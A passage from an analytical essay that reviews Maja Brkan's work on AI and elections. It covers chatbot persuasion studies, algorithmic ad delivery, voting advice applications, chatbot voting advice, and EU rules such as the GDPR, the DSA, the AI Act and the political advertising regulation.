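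Campaigns may still find chatbots useful. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns have begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters, and sometimes to persuade them. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence that the laboratory results carry over to real politics. Nobody has found an effect large enough to change an election, although one remains possible.

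### The platform also chooses the audience

Brkan describes targeting as something a campaign does to voters, but on Facebook and Instagram the advertiser only sets limits, such as an age range and a country. The platform's algorithm then decides who within those limits sees the advertisement, largely by predicting who will respond to it.

Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, examined more than 110,000 advertisements from the 2024 European Parliament elections, in 25 countries. None of the advertisers had targeted men or women specifically. Even so, populist parties' advertisements reached more men. After the researchers accounted for content, age targeting, country and other factors, the gap between the male and female shares of the audience was 6.2 points wider for populist parties. An audience of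 54% men and 46% women would become one of about 57% and 43%. (The paper's abstract calls this a male share 6 points higher, which doubles it.)

The researchers could not look inside the algorithm, which may have learned that men click on populist advertisements more often. Whatever the cause, the parties had not asked for this sorting, so rules that apply only to a campaign's own choices would not cover it.

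### How voting advice applications work

Brkan discusses voting advice applications most fully. These are online questionnaires that compare a user's answers with party positions and show which parties are closest. They are most useful in countries with many similar parties. StemWijzer, the best-known Dutch one, had 6.8 million users before the 2017 national election and about 1.7 million, roughly 10% of the population, before the 2019 European elections. Some people fill it in more than once, so the number of individuals may be lower.

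The makers of a voting advice application choose a set of statements, typically about 30, and record each party's position on them. Users agree or disagree with each statement, and can often mark the subjects they care about most. The software then scores and ranks the parties. This usually takes only simple arithmetic, so "AI" is a loose term for it, as it was for many bots.

The arithmetic still matters. In this invented example, the user agrees with Party A on three statements and with Party B on two.

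| Statement | User | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make public transport free | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Build new nuclear power stations | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Raise taxes on large inheritances | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Expand the main airport | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| **Score, all statements equal** | | **3** | **2** |
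| **Score, last two count double** | | **3** | **4** |

Party A wins if every statement counts the same, and Party B wins if inheritance and the airport count double. That is fine if the user asked for the extra weight, but users cannot see other choices, such as how the program measures agreement. On a five-point scale, one party might match a user exactly on two statements and take the opposite extreme on a third, while another is one step away on all three. A program that counts exact matches will recommend the first party, but one that adds up the distances (four steps against three) will recommend the second.

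Tom Louwerse and Martin Rosema recalculated 2010 results from the voting advice application StemWijzer and reported that most users would have received different advice under another matching method. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues had found in Belgium that the choice of statements also changed how often each party was the top match. Brkan's complaint that sites do not explain their matching is therefore serious. Publishing the formula would help, but someone would also have to test the statements for bias.

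She also complains that many sites do not say whether the organisation behind them has ties to a party. This omission does not show that the applications are rigged, and she gives no example of one that favoured its owner's party. StemWijzer belongs to ProDemos, a publicly funded organisation that promotes knowledge of democracy.

### Do they change votes?

Brkan concludes that the effect of voting advice applications on votes "seems to be limited". Her sources suggest that advice mostly influences people when it names a party they were already considering. Among these sources, Matthew Wall, André Krouwel and Thomas Vitiello followed users of the Dutch site Kieskompas in 2010, and Michael Alvarez and colleagues used data from a Europe-wide application. For comparison, she also cites a 2019 study by Jan Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, which accounted for opinions that shape both the advice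 and the vote. Someone with green opinions, for example, will be advised to vote Green and would probably have done so anyway. After filtering out such shared causes, the study still found an effect on party choice.

People who make these applications helped to write all three studies. Krouwel, who founded Kieskompas, co-wrote two, and Alexander Trechsel, who helped to run the EU Profiler application, co-wrote the third. The results may still be right, but independent evidence is welcome. In 2021 Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz pooled 22 studies and found that people who used an application were more likely to report voting and to change their choice of party. The experiments gave weaker results than the surveys, which suggests that some of the apparent effect comes from the kind of person who seeks advice.

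Brkan's word "limited" fairly summarizes the research, but she infers too quickly from it that the applications might do no harm to democracy. Many Dutch voters consider two or three parties, and moving them from one to another changes the result. In 2017 a seat in the Dutch lower house took about 70,000 votes. If a biased questionnaire had pushed 1% of StemWijzer's 6.8 million users towards the same party, those votes would have been worth nearly a seat. Without a consistent bias, most of the changes would cancel out.

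### Chatbots as voting advisers

Voters can now ask a chatbot for voting advice instead of filling in a questionnaire. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots shortly before the national election of October 2025, giving them the profiles of invented voters. In 56% of cases the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA as the first choice, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their positions. The authority advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

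This is close to the "engrained bias" that Brkan feared, though there is no sign that anyone intended it. It is also harder to correct than bias in a questionnaire. Outsiders can recalculate a questionnaire's scores once its makers publish the formula, but a chatbot has no fixed list of statements or formula to publish, and it may answer the same voter differently the next day.

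## Data protection, the Code of Practice and other EU law

Voting advice applications ask users for their political views, and Brkan's most detailed legal analysis of 2019 concerns what the sites do with the answers. Her example is Kieskompas, a Dutch site that asked users for their year of birth, province, postcode and, optionally, an email address. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* she argues that these details identify the user, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, applies. The answers also reveal political opinions. Article 9 GDPR treats these as special-category data and prohibits processing them unless a listed exception applies. The usual exception is explicit consent, and Brkan writes that sites collecting personal data generally did not ask for it.

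### Does a postcode identify a voter?

Brkan writes that the Kieskompas data "clearly" make users identifiable, but that depends on whether the site asked for the full postcode or only its digits, which Brkan does not specify. A full Dutch postcode has four digits and two letters and covers about 40 people on average, so it will often contain only one person born in a given year. The four digits alone cover about 4,000 people, of whom perhaps 50 were born in a given year. The province adds almost nothing, because the postcode already shows it.

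Under Recital 26 GDPR, which she cites, a person is identifiable if someone could single them out by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering the cost and time involved. Someone with an address list and birth dates could probably put a name to a full postcode and a birth year, but not to just the postcode's four digits and a birth year. An email address usually identifies its owner, but giving one was optional.

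Brkan could have made a stronger argument from the IP address that every website receives. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that even an IP address that changes with each connection can be personal data, if the site's operator has a legal way to identify the user through the internet provider. Her conclusion is therefore probably right for many users, though she offers little proof of it.

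The next step in the argument, from political opinions to the need for explicit consent, is sounder. Answering 30 questions about taxes and immigration does not amount to agreeing that a website may keep the answers. A site run by academics might rely instead on the exception for scientific research, but Dutch law allows this only if asking for consent is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A website can ask by adding a tick box. The site could also avoid most of the problem by calculating the match on the user's device and storing nothing.

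### Fines for European political parties

Brkan's other legal example is a change to the party funding rules, Regulation 2019/493, which took effect two months before the European elections of May 2019. European political parties, such as the European People's Party, are alliances of national parties. According to the European Parliament's *Protection of personal data in the context of elections* (2019), the change made it an offence for a European party or its foundation to deliberately influence a European election, or try to, by taking advantage of someone's breach of data protection law.

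A European party can be fined if it knowingly targets advertisements using voters' data that a consultancy harvested illegally. A national data protection authority must first find that the consultancy broke the law. If there are reasonable grounds to link the breach to the party's campaign, the EU authority that registers and supervises European parties asks a committee of independent experts for an opinion. The EU authority then decides whether to impose a fine, normally 5% of the party's annual budget, and publishes its reasons. If a national court later overturns the finding against the consultancy, the party can ask for a review of the fine.

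The party need not have committed the breach itself, which closes a loophole. But the procedure can easily outlast the campaign, and it does not apply to national parties, which do most of the campaigning in European elections. International IDEA (2024), an intergovernmental organisation that works on elections, explains that the EU has traditionally left campaign and party finance to its member states. The regulation therefore supports Brkan's observation that data protection law now also protects elections, but only for a small group of organisations.

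### Data-driven campaigns and fundamental rights

Brkan considers voters' rights in *EU fundamental rights and democracy implications of data-driven political campaigns* (2020). She uses "data-driven" for campaigns that profile voters from their data and send them targeted messages, and she tests these campaigns against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so a voter cannot normally sue a party or a platform under the Charter alone. Here it serves mainly as a reason for legislation and a limit on it.

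Her argument is strongest on Articles 7 and 8, which protect private life and personal data. Campaigns collect massive amounts of data to profile voters, which can interfere with both rights even if the resulting advertisements persuade nobody.

Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information. Brkan argues that targeting can restrict voters' freedom of information because they receive only some of a party's promises. This argument is harder to turn into a legal claim, since Article 11 refers to interference by public authorities, and a party that tells pensioners about pensions has not stopped them from reading its manifesto. *Double harm to voters* (2020) argues that targeting harms the citizens who were *not* targeted, because they cannot object to a message they never receive or check it against what the party told them. This is a better argument for a public archive of political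 advertisements than for a ban on targeting.

Article 39(2) guarantees free elections to the European Parliament but does not cover national elections. Brkan thinks manipulative targeting may affect this freedom, but says it might be "a step too far" to claim that data-driven campaigns undoubtedly make elections unfree. This is more careful than her 2019 article, which refers to a "severe threat" to democracy, and it fits the evidence that targeting usually adds little to a message's effect.

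Brkan also warns that Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists democracy among the EU's founding values, may be difficult to rely on in a legal claim because another Treaty provision has to give the article concrete expression. Article 10, for example, bases the EU's functioning on representative democracy, and the Court of Justice linked it to Article 2 in this way in *Junqueras Vies* (2019). Brkan therefore treats democracy as a value that manipulation can harm rather than a right that a voter can enforce. Lawyers still dispute how far a claim can rest on Article 2 alone. In 2022 the Commission sued Hungary over a law restricting LGBT content and pleaded a breach of Article 2 as a separate ground.

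### Political opinions and automated decisions

Brkan discusses the legislation most fully in *The regulation of data-driven political campaigns in the EU* (2023), published in the 2022 volume of the *Yearbook of European Law*. She traces the change described in its subtitle, "from data protection to specialized regulation". She starts with the GDPR's rules on political opinions and automated decisions, continues with the party funding rules and the Digital Services Act, and ends with two proposals that EU legislators were still considering.

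Campaigns have several ways around the ban in Article 9. Ruohonen (2023), in *A Note on the Proposed Law for Improving the Transparency*, points to the exception for opinions that people have "manifestly" made public, which a party might apply to social media posts. Parties might also cite a substantial public interest, because Recital 56 GDPR accepts that democracy may require them to compile data on political opinions. Spain relied on this ground in a 2018 law that let parties gather political opinions from websites. On 22 May 2019, while Brkan was finishing her first article, the country's Constitutional Court struck the law down because it lacked adequate safeguards.

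Enforcement can also be mild. In 2023 the European Commission advertised a proposed law on child sexual abuse material to Dutch users of X, selected partly by their political and religious interests. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found in December 2024 that this was unlawful and issued a reprimand.

Article 22 GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. Brkan describes it as allowing decisions without human intervention only in limited cases. It covers campaign advertising only if choosing an advertisement for someone is a "decision" with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan clearly qualifies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, stated in March 2019 that targeted campaign messages might qualify in some circumstances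 and would then generally need explicit consent.

However, a single advertisement barely changes the average voter's mind, so it is hard to call its effect on that voter significant. A campaign may matter because it reaches a million people, but Article 22 concerns the effect on each individual. This is a good reason for the specialised rules mentioned in Brkan's subtitle. *Analysing Political Micro-Targeting from a GDPR Perspective* (Blasi Casagran, 2022) is more optimistic about the existing law, and concludes that micro-targeting as campaigns practise it is probably unlawful if they do not meet the GDPR's conditions.

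### The Code of Practice

The EU's main response to disinformation in 2019 was the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments that Facebook, Google, Twitter and others had accepted in autumn 2018. Brkan cites the Commission communication that called for a code, the later action plan and a recommendation on elections, but she does not examine the Code itself, and neither her text nor the notes reproduced in the Persian translation name it.

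This is a significant gap, because the Code dealt with several of the problems she describes. Platforms promised to close fake accounts, to adopt and enforce clear policies on the misuse of bots, and to show who had paid for a political advertisement and how much. The Commission's communication had gone further and asked platforms to label bots clearly so that nobody would mistake them for people, but the Code let each company decide what counted as misuse.

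In September 2018, before the Code took effect, an advisory group of media organisations, academics and campaigners complained that the Code had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and was "by no means" self-regulation. The Commission's own review in 2020 found that platforms applied it inconsistently. Ruohonen reports that some critics thought any voluntary agreement was bound to fail.

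In June 2022, 34 signatories agreed to a stronger version of the Code of Practice with 44 commitments. It covered malicious deepfakes, required large platforms to report regularly on their progress and aimed to stop those who spread disinformation from earning advertising revenue. Signing remained voluntary, and Twitter left in May 2023.

The Code gained more legal weight on 1 July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have accepted, and the Commission can use the Code as a benchmark when it judges whether they comply with the DSA. In *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, Torrente (2026) announced in October that QuotaClimat had joined as the first signatory specialising in climate information.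 Platforms may still decline a commitment, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation, and to reduce the risks. Unlike data protection law, these duties also cover bots that use no personal data. Platforms may not use special-category data to target advertisements through profiling, and the largest ones must keep a public archive of advertisements. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for defects in the company's advertising archive.

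*The European constitutional way to address disinformation* presents the DSA, the strengthened Code and the AI Act together as a distinctive European model that relies on procedures and risk management. In principle, this means officials do not have to decide which political statements are true. The model also makes success hard to judge, because a platform can file a risk assessment without reducing the risk.

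The results so far are poor. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) found that the DSA had not made it clearer whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising worked. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that Spain's national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act during the general election of 29 November 2026. The Commission had still not updated its election guidelines for platforms when that newsletter appeared on 2 December.

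### Labels for AI-made content

In 2019 Brkan wanted an early regulatory response to deepfakes. The EU's response, Article 50 of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell people they are talking to AI, and deepfakes must carry visible labels and machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The duties apply to companies that make AI systems as well as those that use them, as Constantin notes in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026).

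Article 50 also contains a rule close to Brkan's earlier proposal that automated journalism should have both human review and editorial responsibility. A publisher must disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The labels will help voters most when the person posting a video is willing to obey the law. Someone who fakes a recording two days before an election will not label it, and the labelling duty does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act classes AI systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the stricter rules for them until December 2027.

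### The political advertising regulation

The less important of the two proposals Brkan discussed in her later article was a recast, or consolidated rewrite, of the party funding rules. The Commission's November 2021 draft kept the fines for exploiting data breaches and added duties for European parties to be open about their political advertising. The EU adopted the recast in late 2025.

The other proposal became Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label and a notice showing who paid, how much, and whether anyone used personal data to choose the audience. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026), a pilot of a public EU archive for these notices opened on 12 October 2026, but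 using it is voluntary for now. The Commission has not announced when using it will become compulsory.

The final regulation limits targeting more strictly than the Commission's proposal did. The proposal banned targeting based on special-category data unless the person gave explicit consent. Under the regulation, a campaign or platform needs explicit consent to use any personal data to target political advertisements online, and must have collected the data directly from the person. The regulation bans profiling based on special-category data even with consent.

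These rules would have stopped Cambridge Analytica from using data about its survey-takers' Facebook friends, but they do not ban psychographic profiling as such. Openness to experience is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, so a party could still target people by that trait if those people had knowingly supplied the data and agreed. The regulation also covers the platform's own choice of audience.

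Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of adapting to the rules. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Its ban took effect on 6 October 2025 and also covers advertisements about social issues. Politicians and other users can still post about politics for free.

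Neither company's withdrawal has removed political advertising completely. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Meta rejects prohibited advertisements when someone alerts it to them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures to enforce the rules on political advertising during Hungary's April 2026 election. An advertisement that gets past a ban may be worse for voters than a legal one, because it may appear without the label and notice.

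The ban may also have hurt other German parties more than the far-right AfD. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, examined the three months before Germany's 2025 election, when parties and other groups spent about €14 million on online political advertising. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me argues that the ban probably helped the AfD in the Saxony-Anhalt state election of September 2026. But spending figures cannot show how many votes the other parties lost, and the small effects found in advertising experiments suggest that the number was modest.

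Who Targets Me blames the legislators, and thinks the platforms would probably have kept running political advertisements if the regulation had covered only transparency and the identity of advertisers. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, blames the companies and accuses them of acting out of calculation. He wants politicians to discuss how to make social media more democratic rather than when they can advertise on Google and Meta again. Under the regulation, the companies could still have sold political advertisements without using personal data to choose the audience, but this product would have been less valuable, and uncertainty about what counts as political would have remained. In November 2026 the European Commission met with the affected groups to discuss clearer rules and easier compliance (*Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political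 Advertising Regulation*, 2026).

### Freedom of expression

That uncertainty is also central to the free-expression objection. Political speech normally has strong legal protection, and a charity that campaigns on climate policy may not know whether its advertisement counts as political. If a mistake can lead to a large fine, a platform has good reason to refuse the advertisement. Ruohonen describes fears that the proposal would cover even unpaid political speech, and recommends stating the exemption for personal opinions in the articles, not just in the introductory recitals. The final regulation does this. It also covers an issue advertisement only if it is designed to influence a vote or legislation, which is narrower than the proposal but still includes much campaigning by charities.

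The usual reply is that freedom of expression is not absolute. Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, point out that some European countries ban political parties from advertising on television during elections. The regulation is milder than these bans because it lets a party make any lawful argument and restricts only how the party uses personal data to choose its audience.

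The European Court of Human Rights partly supports this reply. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a British ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, partly because the campaigners could still use other media, including the internet. That reason is weaker in the EU now that Meta and Google are closed to political advertisers. Although the companies made that decision, not the legislators, a court assessing whether the regulation is proportionate could still consider its practical effects.
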